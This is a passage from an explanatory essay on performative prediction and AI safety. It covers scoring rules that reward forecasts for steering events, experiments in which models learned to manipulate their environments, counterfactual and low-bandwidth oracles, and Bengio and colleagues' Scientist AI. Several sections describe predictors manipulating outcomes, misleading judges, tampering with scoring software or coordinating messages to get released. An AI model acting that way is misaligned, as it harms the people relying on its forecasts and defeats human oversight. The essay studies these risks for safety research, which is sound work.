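| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 80% | 82.1% | 0.147 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

If the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, at least one fixed point exists, a result that *Performative Prediction* (2023) credits to Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. For a single probability, this is because the curve f(r) starts at or above zero and ends at or below one, so it must meet the line f(r) = r somewhere. If the response has a jump, there may be no correct announcement. Suppose the government guarantees all deposits whenever the newspaper announces a risk of 50% or more. The risk is 10% with the guarantee and 70% without it. Any announcement of 50% or more is then wrong because the risk falls to 10%, and any lower announcement is wrong because the risk stays at 70%.

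The newspaper has the opposite difficulty, because it can choose from three honest announcements. A score that treats "run" and "no run" alike gives 10% and 90% the same expected value, since both leave the same amount of uncertainty, but the difference matters to the bank's customers. Elections can have this structure too. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* quotes an analysis of opinion polls, which shows that there may be a poll result that the vote would confirm if it were published, even though a different candidate would have won without a published poll.

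The AI gets its best score by dishonestly announcing 100%. This is 5.4 points too high, but the announcement leaves so little uncertainty about the outcome that the score still improves.

### Predictable worlds score better

An honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p). This is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero when the outcome is certain. If the forecaster can't affect p, this expected score just reflects how hard the question is. If it can, it can also improve its score by making the outcome more predictable.

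The newspaper can't remove this incentive by replacing the Brier score with another strictly proper scoring rule. If higher scores are better, the expected score of an honest forecast under any such rule is a convex function of the probability, so it curves upwards towards the ends. Oesterheld and colleagues use this to show that a fixed point between two others never has the best score. The honest 60% forecast therefore always scores worse than at least one of 10% and 90%.

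Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, points out that a predictor asked to forecast inflation, crime or deaths could gain by pushing the world towards predictable outcomes, and that in the extreme case "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one". Abram Demski's 2019 short story, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, describes a forecasting system that its makers set up to maximise accuracy and that ends up interfering with the world. One character keeps thinking of Orwell's boot stamping on a human face forever, because it would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error". The incentive in the story follows from the mathematics, though the story itself proves nothing about real systems.

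### How far the best report is from the truth

The earlier recipe for proper scores took a convex function g. With a report r that influences the outcome, the expected score is

g(r) + (f(r) − r) g′(r),

and its slope as r changes is

f′(r) g′(r) + (f(r) − r) g″(r).

At a fixed point, the second term is zero but the first usually isn't, so a small move away from honesty raises the score. The exceptions are points where the report has no influence or where g is flat, which for the Brier score is only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove more generally that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases with exactly one fixed point where some other report scores better. If the response f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, the best report is almost never a fixed point, apart from forecasts of 0% or 100%.

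Suppose doctors tend to hold back demanding treatments from hospital patients with poor forecasts, so that each extra 10 points of reported risk of death add 2 points of actual risk. For a patient whose fixed point is 30%, the report with the best expected Brier score is 23.3%, which lowers the actual risk to 28.7%. For a patient whose fixed point is 70%, the best report is 76.7%, which raises the actual risk to 71.3%. Among 1,000 patients like the second, reporting 76.7% instead of 70% causes about 13 more deaths and improves the expected score from 0.210 to 0.207.

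Setting the slope to zero also shows how large the error can be. If L is the greatest influence of the report on the outcome (0.2 for these patients), then for two outcomes

|r − f(r)| ≤ L × |g′(r)| / g″(r).

The bound for more than two outcomes has the same form, with the slope and curvature of g taken in several dimensions. With two outcomes, the bound for the Brier score is L × |r − 0.5|, which gives 5.3 points for either patient, exactly the error found above. This bound is never more than L/2 for the Brier score, or about 0.22L for the log score, which is a reason to prefer the log score when a forecast will be public.

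This error can be made small by choosing g(r) = eᴷʳ with a large K. The ratio of slope to curvature is then 1/K everywhere, so the error is at most L/K. With L = 0.2 and K = 20, the best report is within one percentage point of the truth. But the penalty for a given small error is then about 22,000 times as large near 75% as near 25%, so a model trained this way might learn almost nothing about events with low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the guarantee gets tighter. The rule also still scores some fixed points higher than others. In the bank example, 90% scores higher than 10%. Using the rule's mirror image would reverse this, but somebody has to know in advance that 10% is the better outcome.

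With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every possible response of a given strength. The possible combinations of three probabilities that add up to one form a triangle, which always contains paths along which the expected score of an honest report stays constant. A predictor that misreports along such a path loses comparatively little score, and the true probabilities may respond to the report by shifting in a direction that raises the score. The proof shows only that a small error is unavoidable, about 1.3% of L when L is small, and doesn't establish how close to that minimum a scoring rule can get.

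Oesterheld and colleagues ran simulations to see how large the errors get with an ordinary Brier score. With two outcomes and a straight-line response, the worst error was L/2 for values of L up to 0.5, which is 10 points at L = 0.2 and 25 points at L = 0.5. They then generated 1,000 random responses with five outcomes and obtained results for 948. The average distance between the best report and the actual probabilities was 0.10, equivalent to moving about 7 points of probability from one outcome to another. In the middle half of cases, the equivalent shift was between 3 and 10 points. The forecast had a good deal of influence in these invented worlds, so the figures are better evidence of what is possible than of what to expect from a forecast of, say, next month's rainfall.

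### Harm that accuracy does not reveal

A prediction can do harm even when nobody optimises a performative score. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) describes a medical centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because it has side effects. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner on average, so the centre reserves the therapy for those with the best forecasts. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients it would have helped.

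An example with invented figures shows why the usual check would miss this. There are 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone received the therapy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 of those with fast-growing ones survived six months, and the model learned these rates. Under the new policy, 60 of the patients with slow-growing tumours still survive, but only 20 of those with fast-growing ones do. Medical researchers often judge a model by its discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen survivor had a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died (ties count half). Discrimination rises from 0.60 before the change to 0.71 after it, so the model appears to have improved even though 20 more patients died.

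Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this happens under quite ordinary conditions. If everyone used to receive a treatment, the treatment doesn't hurt, and the new policy gives it only to patients with good forecasts, discrimination stays the same or improves, however accurate the model was to begin with. In their numerical experiments, which avoided extreme treatment effects, harmful policies sometimes raised discrimination by more than 0.1. They assume two groups of patients and an old policy of treating everybody or nobody, which real hospitals seldom have, so the results below are a warning about how to read the measure and not a diagnostic tool.

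| Who received the treatment before | Whom the new policy treats | If discrimination rises | If discrimination falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Harm | Benefit |
| Everybody | Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Benefit | Harm |
| Nobody | Patients likely to do well | Benefit | Harm |
| Everybody | Patients likely to do well | Harm | Benefit |

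The top row covers a common use of risk models, such as giving cholesterol-lowering drugs to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack. If the drugs work, those people have fewer heart attacks, and the model gets worse at telling them apart from everyone else. A hospital that monitors only accuracy might then withdraw the model even though it was helping to save lives.

A calibration check would have exposed the problem with the radiotherapy policy, because the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival and only 20% survived. But van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model is useless for doctors' decisions if it is well calibrated both before and after they start using it. If 40% of a group survived under the old policy, and the same forecast of 40% is still correct under the new one, then the new policy hasn't changed that group's survival rate.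 A hospital that requires good calibration at both times is therefore requiring that the model leave each group's survival rate unchanged, although within a group a treatment could still save some patients and kill as many others.

If the centre retrains its model on the new records, the evidence of harm will disappear. The model will give patients with fast-growing tumours a 20% chance of survival, the centre will keep withholding radiotherapy, and 20% will survive. The forecast is now a fixed point, honest and well calibrated, but the harm continues. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) cites related research in which people relied too heavily on a model, and the model's false-alarm rate rose when it was later trained on cases that its own predictions had influenced.

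Doctors often use a 1% chance of recovery as a threshold when they decide whether to continue treatment after a cardiac arrest. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compared ten models on patients from whom doctors had withdrawn life support. Depending on the model, between 0.6% and 52.0% of these patients fell below the threshold. For nearly a fifth of the whole sample, one model estimated a chance of at most 1% and another estimated more than 10%. A patient who dies after doctors withdraw treatment is recorded as not having recovered, so the 1% forecast looks right, and nobody can find out whether 10% would have been closer.

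### A model trained on past events

Most forecasting models learn from events that have already happened, and there is a good argument that this training gives such a model no incentive to influence events. Nothing it outputs during training can change whether a bank failed in 2019. A report that would have caused a bank run gets the same score as any other report equally far from the recorded outcome, so gradient descent never rewards the model for having influence.

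A model that tries to match its own expectations, without counting the effect of the match on its score, can settle only at a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than optimising the score directly, because the forecasts are honest and no goal determines which fixed point the model reaches. That depends instead on where the model starts. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly updates its forecast, each time announcing the risk that its last announcement produced. The forecast falls to 10% if it starts at 50%, but rises to 90% if it starts at 70%, so the bank can still fail even though the model wasn't aiming for that.

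*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) compared learning methods that account for their own influence with methods that ignore it. Its analysis indicates that accounting for this influence can increase the side effects. Some proposed remedies, such as the counterfactual oracle or the consequence-invariant training that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, extend the argument about past data.

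Hudson lists four ways in which steering could arise even though nobody trains a model on the effects of its predictions.

1. The model may search, comparing several possible forecasts by the score it expects from each. Designers might build this in, or the model might learn it. In the bank example, a search for the best expected Brier score ends at 100%.

2. Some process other than gradient descent may select among models. Suppose the *Herald* and the *Tribune* each cover 100 banks like the one above, and the *Herald* always announces 60% while the *Tribune* announces 90%. Both are right, with 60 and 90 bank runs. But the *Tribune* has a Brier score of 0.09 against 0.24, so readers who want accurate forecasts switch to the *Tribune*.

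3. The model may generalise in an unwanted way. On past events, reporting what will probably happen and reporting whatever will score best give identical answers, so the training data cannot favour one over the other. The answers differ only once people read the forecasts and the model can tell that they do.

4. Developers may build powerful models by some method that doesn't use gradients, in which case the argument above no longer applies.

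Hudson doesn't estimate how likely any of these routes is. The argument from past data is strongest for a model that developers train once and then leave alone. It weakens with every round of selection based on how well the model performed in use.

### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the second route in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They call an incentive present if influencing the world would improve the model's score, and revealed if the model learns in training to act on it. A present incentive can stay hidden for years until a change in the training method reveals it.

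In their simplest test, a model repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so it should predict zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero on the next round. A prediction just above 0.5 adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current round but reduces the error on the next.

Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never used the trick. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common method for tuning a model's settings, without changing the score. This method trains many copies side by side and periodically replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of models from the best 20%. With large populations, the models often learned to make the high predictions. A model that has just manipulated its surroundings is in an easy environment at the next comparison, so it does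 well and gets copied.

Another test was a version of the prisoner's dilemma that a model plays against its own past. Cooperating subtracts half a point from the current round and adds a full point to the next. The researchers trained the model to care only about the current round, so it should never cooperate. This was evidently not enough to make it ignore the future, because population-based training again often produced cooperation. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, also produced cooperation in three of five runs, without any population. Those models kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. They usually repeated their last action, so most of the cooperative moves they learned from came just after another one, when the reward was higher, which made cooperating seem to increase the reward.

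Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that predicts which article a user will click. Showing an article increases interest in that topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner than ordinary training did, but it also changed users' interests more and changed the mix of users faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The extra influence appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, and below that level population-based training caused less change than ordinary training. Perhaps selection favors influence only once a model is fairly good, in which case tests on weak models would be falsely reassuring.

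The researchers tried a remedy called context swapping, which repeatedly moves each model to a different copy of the environment, so that another model gets the benefit of any manipulation. In the two small tests this reduced the behaviour almost to its normal level, though with ten models and a selection step after every round, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time. It didn't work well in the recommender. All of these are toy environments, and the researchers deliberately built in the opportunity for influence. The experiments show that a routine change in training can expose an incentive that was harmless before, but they don't measure how often that happens in commercial systems.

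### Language models that learn from their own forecasts

Newer language-model forecasters no longer learn only from the past. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains models by having them forecast events that haven't happened yet. Every evening the system gives the model about 500 new questions, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas on a certain day will be 84–85°F. The model has to search the web at least once before it gives a probability. About a day later the system looks up the outcomes, scores the stored forecasts and updates the model. Three open models became more accurate and better calibrated over successive rounds.

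Here the outcome comes after the forecast and determines its score, so training would reward a forecast that helped make itself come true, if it reached anyone who could act on it. Other deployed models influence their future training less directly. *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop* (Wang, Cai and colleagues) gives the example of a language model that serves one group of users badly. Those users ask it fewer questions, so the next version has less data about them.

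Training on human approval encourages steering more directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback explicitly rewards outputs for their effect on the people who evaluate them, which favours answers that steer people. Wen and colleagues' results, in which models learned to mislead their judges, fit this argument about incentives well. Reading a model's explanation may not show whether it is steering in a particular case, since Xu and colleagues warn that a forecaster's written reasoning can be coherent without supporting its conclusion.

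A forecaster can earn better scores by understanding events or by making them easier to predict, so we can't tell which it has done from its scores either. We can rule out the second explanation for forecasts of the temperature in Dallas, but not if Han and colleagues' system published its share price forecasts to a million investors every evening and trained on the next day's closing prices.

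## Keeping the answer's effects out of the objective

Han and colleagues could publish those share price forecasts without rewarding the model for moving the market, as long as no forecast that people had read counted in training. But forecasts are only useful if people read them. Researchers have proposed several ways around this problem, all of which try to keep the effects of a published answer out of what training rewards.

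### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed the counterfactual oracle. After it writes an answer, but before anyone can see it, a random device decides whether the episode will be an erasure, which happens with some small probability. In an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. Software stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule. In every other episode, the software gives the oracle a reward of zero and shuts it down before people read the answer.

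Let I be 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and let ε be the probability of an erasure. If the oracle answers o and the true value turns out to be F, its reward is I × S(F, o), and its expected reward is

ε × E(S(F, o) | I = 1) + (1 − ε) × 0.

The answer o affects only the first term. When o is erased, nobody has read it, so F can't depend on it, and the proof that honest reporting is optimal applies again. The best report is E(F | I = 1), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

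If the risk of a run on the bank is 12% on a day without a forecast, the counterfactual oracle reports 12%. When the newspaper prints this, the risk falls to 10.9%, so the forecast is slightly wrong but does no harm.

The same arrangement removes the reward for persuading readers to release the oracle, because the oracle has already received a reward of zero by the time anyone reads its message. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle gains nothing by changing the first. All of this assumes that the oracle can't tamper with the scoring software.

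One erasure can cover many questions, with the scores added together. People can also ask for a quantity's most likely value and the probability that this value is correct. Those answers can be scored with the combined reward for correctness and calibration that Damani and colleagues later used to train a language model.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, company number i earns 26 − i, so profits range from 25 down to 0. If investors and customers see it, the company earns 70% of that amount plus 60% of the predicted profit. The network learned only from erasures, the episodes in which nobody saw its prediction. Its error fell to zero in those episodes but not when its predictions were published.

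Consider a company that would earn 6 if nobody published a forecast. The network predicts 6, people read this, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Announcing 7.8 instead would raise its profit to 8.88. The only announcement that comes true is the solution of

x = 4.2 + 0.6x,

which is 10.5. A perfectly trained counterfactual oracle would still answer 6. Over all 26 companies, its published forecasts would have an average squared error of about 19, which corresponds to a typical miss of 4.4.

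Whether 6 is a bad answer depends on what people want it for. Someone deciding whether to buy shares after the announcement wants to know what the company will earn, while someone asking about danger usually wants the figure that would hold if the answer had no effect. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, points out that when we ask an oracle to identify future risks, we hope its predictions will be wrong. The 2014 Ebola projection was a forecast of this kind.

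### Training episodes chosen by chance

Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design in terms of ordinary machine learning. The correct answers come from the world and don't depend on the model's output, just as a photograph's label doesn't depend on an image classifier's output. Training continues for as long as people use the model, on randomly selected episodes.

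*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, an earlier post by Paul Christiano, recommends making that decision only after the model has answered. If the model can't predict which answers will count, it can't behave well on those alone. Training a model once on old records doesn't give this assurance, because the questions people ask in 2026 may differ from the recorded ones in ways the model can detect.

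Wei Dai nevertheless thinks it "seems wrong or misleading" to call the design safe, as Armstrong and O'Rourke do. In the discussion below the post, Alex Turner objects that a sufficiently capable system might tamper with the physical computer that calculates the score. Dai at first thinks this risk is small, then finds it harder to dismiss. A model that tries to match the true outcome and a model that tries to get a good score recorded behave identically in training until one of them has a chance to tamper. Even the first might try to change the outcome to fit its answer. Dai concludes that we need a model that ignores any influence it has over the outcome, and that this is a rather unnatural thing for training to produce. This is a problem of wrongly learned goals, which a better score can't be relied on to fix.

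### The price of an erasure

The oracle learns slowly because it learns only from erasures. A central bank that asks for an inflation forecast every month and hides one in twenty gets a new training example every 20 months, on average. If the hospital network hides the forecasts for 1% of its 10,000 patients, the oracle can learn from 100 patients a year, about ten of whom die. A complication that affects one patient in 1,000 would turn up among them about once in ten years.

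Hiding more forecasts means that more patients miss any benefit from them. Suppose that nurses use the forecasts to decide whom to phone, and that this saves five lives for every 1,000 patients. If the network hides 10% of its forecasts, it gets about 100 deaths a year to learn from, but about five of those patients would have lived if a nurse had seen their forecast. Because the hidden forecasts are chosen at random, managers can compare patients whose forecasts were hidden with the rest to find out whether the forecasts save lives. Developers need to hide fewer forecasts if they train on old records first.

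People also have to avoid asking the question again until the outcome is known. If the central bank's forecast is hidden and the staff put the same question to a second oracle, they will act on the second answer. The first oracle's best report then accounts for those actions, so it no longer describes a world without forecasts. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect this to happen often, because people want answers to all their questions and will ask again in different words. Related questions can cause the same problem, since a published forecast of wheat prices reveals a good deal about a hidden forecast of bread prices.

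The absence of a forecast can affect what people do. If the newspaper has printed the bank's risk every morning for three years, a blank space might frighten more depositors than "12%" would. The oracle would then correctly predict a panic that happens only when its answer is missing.

Holtman proposes a version that never actually erases an answer. The oracle calculates its answer using a model of the world in which its screen always stays blank, but people in the real world read everything it writes. The learning system must work out how people behave when the screen is blank, though its records contain no such case. Holtman suggests learning this from occasions when people got the answer to an unrelated question, since that would have told them as little about the present question as a blank screen. This is much easier than hiding forecasts, but nobody can ever compare the oracle's answer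 with what happens when people don't read it.

### When another forecast is still public

Suppose two firms each run a counterfactual oracle, and both ask about the company that would earn 6. Investors respond to a single published forecast, or to the average of two, in the way described above. When the first firm's answer is erased, investors still read the second firm's. If the second firm's answer is 6, the company earns 7.8, so the first oracle learns to answer 7.8. Investors then read 7.8 when the second oracle's answer is erased, so the second oracle learns to answer 8.88. The oracles keep adjusting until both answer 10.5, the fixed point that the erasures were meant to avoid.

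For this company, the fixed point is just a different answer. With the bank, two oracles that started at 70% would push each other's answers up to 90%. Rubi and Johannes give the example of OpenAI and DeepMind both forecasting semiconductor prices, and conclude that counterfactual oracles don't reliably stay counterfactual when there are several.

The firms could share a random device, so that all their forecasts disappear on the same days. This requires competitors to cooperate, and it doesn't address human pundits. Rubi and Johannes also consider an oracle that predicts a world where nobody can build oracles. Such a world might still produce useful research on AI safety, but people in it would have no reason to work out good policies for delaying advanced AI. Nobody knows how to train such an oracle, because a random device can't arrange for a question to be resolved in a world without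 oracles. A compromise is to predict what would happen if a very simple oracle, with a fixed set of probabilities, gave the answer instead, so that the prediction is at least about a world close to ours.

Erasures remove the oracle's reward for manipulating readers, but an accurate prediction of manipulative text is still manipulative. If the hospital asks what a drug company's next brochure will say, the best-scoring answer is the brochure, including its sales talk. Wei Dai raises a more serious case, in which the oracle predicts that a hostile AI or government will control its scores by the time the outcome is known. The best-scoring answer is then whatever that party will reward. Inaccurate predictions can also be dangerous, since an oracle that imitates an expert might reproduce the expert's knowledge but get their values slightly wrong.

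### Answers from a short list

An oracle that can only answer "yes" or "no" can't do much to persuade its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke's low-bandwidth oracle chooses from a list of answers that people have checked in advance. For more general questions, people might estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow any shorter answer. People read every answer, so they can use every episode for training.

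The list prevents the oracle from writing a persuasive letter, but the oracle can still influence the outcome. If the newspaper accepted only whole percentages, announcing 100% would still get the best Brier score. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose answers don't depend on whether anyone knows them, such as which line of a program contains a bug. They also allow questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that the answer with the highest expected reward when the oracle gives a blank answer still has the highest expected reward when people read the oracle's choice.

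Suppose the question is which of three shares will do best next week. In their scheme, a share that finishes in place r out of n earns the oracle a reward of (n − r)/(n − 1), which is 1 for first place and 0 for last. Suppose also that investors rush to buy whichever share the oracle names, and that their buying adds two percentage points to that share's return.

| Share | Return if the oracle names none | Return if the oracle names it | Its place if named | Oracle's reward |
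| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | 7% | First | 1 |
| B | 4% | 6% | First | 1 |
| C | 1% | 3% | Last | 0 |

Share A would have done best without any announcement, but naming B earns the oracle just as much reward as naming A, because the announcement lifts B above A. So the question is not top answer preserving. It would be if the announcement added only half a point, because B would then reach 4.5% and stay behind A. It would also be if the announcement added the full two points but the oracle's reward were the return on the share it named, because naming A would earn 7% and naming B 6%. To check the condition in advance, people need to know roughly how investors would respond to each possible answer.

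The reward must also depend on only one episode. An oracle that maximised its total reward over a year might do best with a series of answers that were individually harmless but dangerous together. For the same reason, people can't safely get longer answers just by combining several oracles. Suppose they have checked all 32 possible five-bit messages and trust them, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five, but they wouldn't have checked the 1,024 possible combinations. If both oracles are rewarded only after people have read the whole message, each may do best by supplying half of a message that gets them both released.

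This can't happen if people can check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before they ask the second. An engineer might be looking for one faulty component among 1,024, arranged on 32 circuit boards. She can ask the first oracle which board is faulty and replace that board with a spare. If the machine now works, she rewards the first oracle and asks a second which of the board's 32 components is faulty.

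A list of possible answers is useful only if somebody has already thought of the right one. Even a short answer can do great damage if people act on it, such as a "yes" when asked whether to close a hospital. Armstrong and O'Rourke let people reward answers by their own later judgement, which considerably widens the range of questions that can be asked. However, people's approval then becomes the proxy, with the problems that Wen and colleagues measured.

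### Recording who said what

Bengio and colleagues instead change what the predictor learns from and what it learns to do. They proposed their design, Scientist AI, in 2025, and in 2026 they published a long safety argument for its main component, the Predictor. The Predictor estimates the probability that a given statement about the world is true.

A language model that learns to continue human text also learns to continue lies, threats and sales talk. In Scientist AI, software first rewrites nearly every source as a record of who said what. For example, the Predictor learns that the Flat Earth Society's website said in 2025 that the Earth is accelerating upwards at 9.8 m/s², not that the claim is true. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts.

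Take a patient who died at home. The record says that a certain doctor wrote "heart disease" on the death certificate. Whether heart disease was really the cause is a separate statement, which nobody observed. Suppose it causes half of such deaths, and that doctors write it on 90% of the certificates where it was the cause and 40% of those where it wasn't. It then appears on 65% of certificates, and when it does appear, the probability that it is true is

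(0.5 × 0.9) / 0.65 = 0.69.

A system that treated the certificate as a fact would give a probability of 1. Suppose a pathologist independently agrees with the doctor, and that this pathologist says "heart disease" in 80% of cases where it is true and 10% of cases where it is false. The probability then rises to 0.95.

A second model, the Explainer, proposes unobserved statements that might account for each record. Whenever a source makes a claim, one of the statements must be that the claim is true. The Predictor assigns probabilities to the statements, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the statements explain the data. Users can then ask whether heart disease killed a patient, as well as what a doctor would say about the death.

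The weak point in this example is the 40%, because nobody observed the true causes and the Predictor has to infer how often doctors are wrong. If doctors all make the same mistake, a variable that actually means "what a doctor would conclude" explains the certificates as well as the truth does, and the Predictor becomes a human simulator. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to favour the truth, because one fact can explain many measurements and many people's claims and is therefore a more compact explanation. Christiano and colleagues feared that a preference for simplicity would instead favour the human simulator once the predictor was large enough.

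Experiments could partly settle which of them is right, but the 2026 paper contains none. It lists requirements for the rewriting software but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues suggest tests, such as checking whether the Predictor gives consistent answers to paraphrases and translations of a question. They acknowledge that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, since the Predictor might have beliefs that nobody can put into words. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem, which they also apply to Scientist AI, is another reason for doubt.

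### Training that ignores consequences

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior. This starts from a broad prior that favours short explanations of the world, then reweights the explanations by how well they fit a fixed set of records. The objective reaches its minimum only when every answer equals the posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues call such answers honest, though the answers can still be wrong if the data are poor. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so the group's accuracy claims hold only in the limit of enough data and computing power. The group also wants to train the Predictor from scratch, which gives up the head start of an existing language model.

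Consequence-invariant training also restricts how developers reach this target. The objective, the rule for updating the model and the choice of which version to keep must not depend on the consequences of publishing the model's answers. For example, developers could not use the better scores of the *Tribune*'s published forecasts as a reason to prefer its forecaster to the *Herald*'s. They may include the effects of past forecasts in the data for a later model, but only as ordinary observations. The Predictor should still learn to predict consequences, including those of its own answers, but training must never reward it for bringing them about.

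Bengio and colleagues also give a stricter, mathematical version of this idea, which they illustrate with a random walk. A counter moves one step left or right each turn. The chance of a step to the right equals the published forecast, as long as the forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in that range is therefore accurate, so a predictor could steer the counter towards +10 by forecasting 75% whenever the counter is below 10 and 25% whenever it is above.

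The mathematical condition is that swapping futures that the prior treats alike must leave the predictor's answers unchanged. In this example, left and right are interchangeable, so a predictor that forecasts 75% at −3 must forecast 25% at +3, and the forecast at zero must be 50%. The 25% forecast at +3 pushes the counter away from +10, so the steering no longer works.

A predictor that always pushed the counter towards zero would treat left and right alike, so the condition permits it. In general, the protection the condition gives depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper does not analyse. A half-trained model will almost certainly violate the condition, so Bengio and colleagues instead require that the training process not favour a predictor over its mirror image. They concede that this is hard to verify from a model's answers, and that it is still unclear exactly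 how the mathematical condition relates to the plain ban on rewarding consequences.

### Choosing what to publish

The Predictor can estimate what would happen if people read a particular answer. A separate program, the scaffold, uses these estimates to look for an answer that would still be accurate after publication. For the company in the experiment, the scaffold would publish 10.5, whereas a counterfactual oracle would give 6.

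The bank has three such answers, 10%, 60% and 90%. Bengio and colleagues require the scaffold to choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm, which would select 10%. If no accurate answer exists, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. In the earlier example, the government guarantees deposits whenever the newspaper announces a risk of at least 50%, which cuts the risk from 70% to 10%. The most accurate whole percentage to announce is 49%, which is 21 points too low and leaves the bank without the guarantee. Announcing 50% would be 40 points too high but would probably save the bank. Somebody still has to decide whether accuracy or safety matters more, but they do it in code that others can read and dispute.

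A guardrail then checks the chosen answer. People specify a harmful event, and the Predictor estimates its probability both if the answer is published and if the system gives no prediction. If publishing would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set limit, the system withholds the answer. With a limit of 0.5, it would withhold an answer that raised the probability of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, because the log-odds would rise by 0.69. It would publish an answer that raised the probability only to 0.11%, a rise of about 0.1 in log-odds.

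If their effects on the log-odds add up, a hundred answers of that second kind could bring the probability of harm to about 93%. Limiting each answer's effect therefore doesn't limit their combined effect, and Bengio and colleagues have to assume separately that the whole sequence is safe. They also assume that giving no answer is the cautious choice, which is often untrue in a hospital, where a nurse without a forecast may phone the wrong patient.

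### What the safety theorem proves

The guardrail depends on the Predictor's own estimates of harm, so a Predictor that underestimates harm could let its own harmful answers through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if its published answers, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than an acceptable total. Their main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor.

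They group all possible Predictors into bands with similar values of the training objective. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the Predictors are random. Let C be the largest factor by which training multiplies that fraction within a band. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof is short. Within each band, the fraction of dangerous Predictors is at most C × R, so the average over all bands can't be higher. If at most one Predictor in a million is dangerous in any band, and training multiplies this by at most 1,000, the probability of getting a dangerous Predictor is at most one in 1,000. The harder part is showing that C and R are small, which the paper argues for but does not prove.

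The argument about R is that serious harm takes many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and that 100 users would be harmed only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of Predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

This calculation depends almost entirely on the assumption that mistakes are independent. A neural network's mistakes often have a common cause. A Predictor that has learned to treat any friendly message as harmless might make all 10,000 mistakes at once. If one in 1,000 Predictors has learned this, the fraction of dangerous Predictors is one in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues offer the figure only as an illustration, and the theorem itself doesn't assume independence. They acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common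 if the harmful mistakes coincide with ways in which Predictors easily vary.

The case for a small C rests on consequence-invariant training. If nothing in training rewards consequences, training can favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for example if they happen to be easier to learn. This removes the most obvious reason for C to be large, but it doesn't establish C's value, and in practice nobody can calculate C or R. Finding many dangerous Predictors in a band would refute the claim that R is small, but an unsuccessful search wouldn't confirm it. The bands that matter most are also hard to sample, because random networks almost never predict well.

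A simpler result doesn't use C or R. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior is safe with the guardrail in place, the Predictor eventually will be too. This result doesn't cover the imperfect models that developers would have in the meantime.

The theorem measures danger using the posterior's estimates, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile queries, and data chosen to steer the result. They don't cover several Predictors that influence one another, the situation in which the counterfactual oracles failed. They leave it to people to define the harmful event, and admit that finding a definition that withstands strong optimisation might amount to solving the whole alignment problem.

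Some may object that a system that only predicts will lose out to systems that can also run experiments and use tools. Bengio and colleagues reply that the scaffold can do these things while the Predictor only predicts. This may make the design more competitive, but their theorem doesn't cover the Predictor and scaffold together.

### Which questions each design can answer

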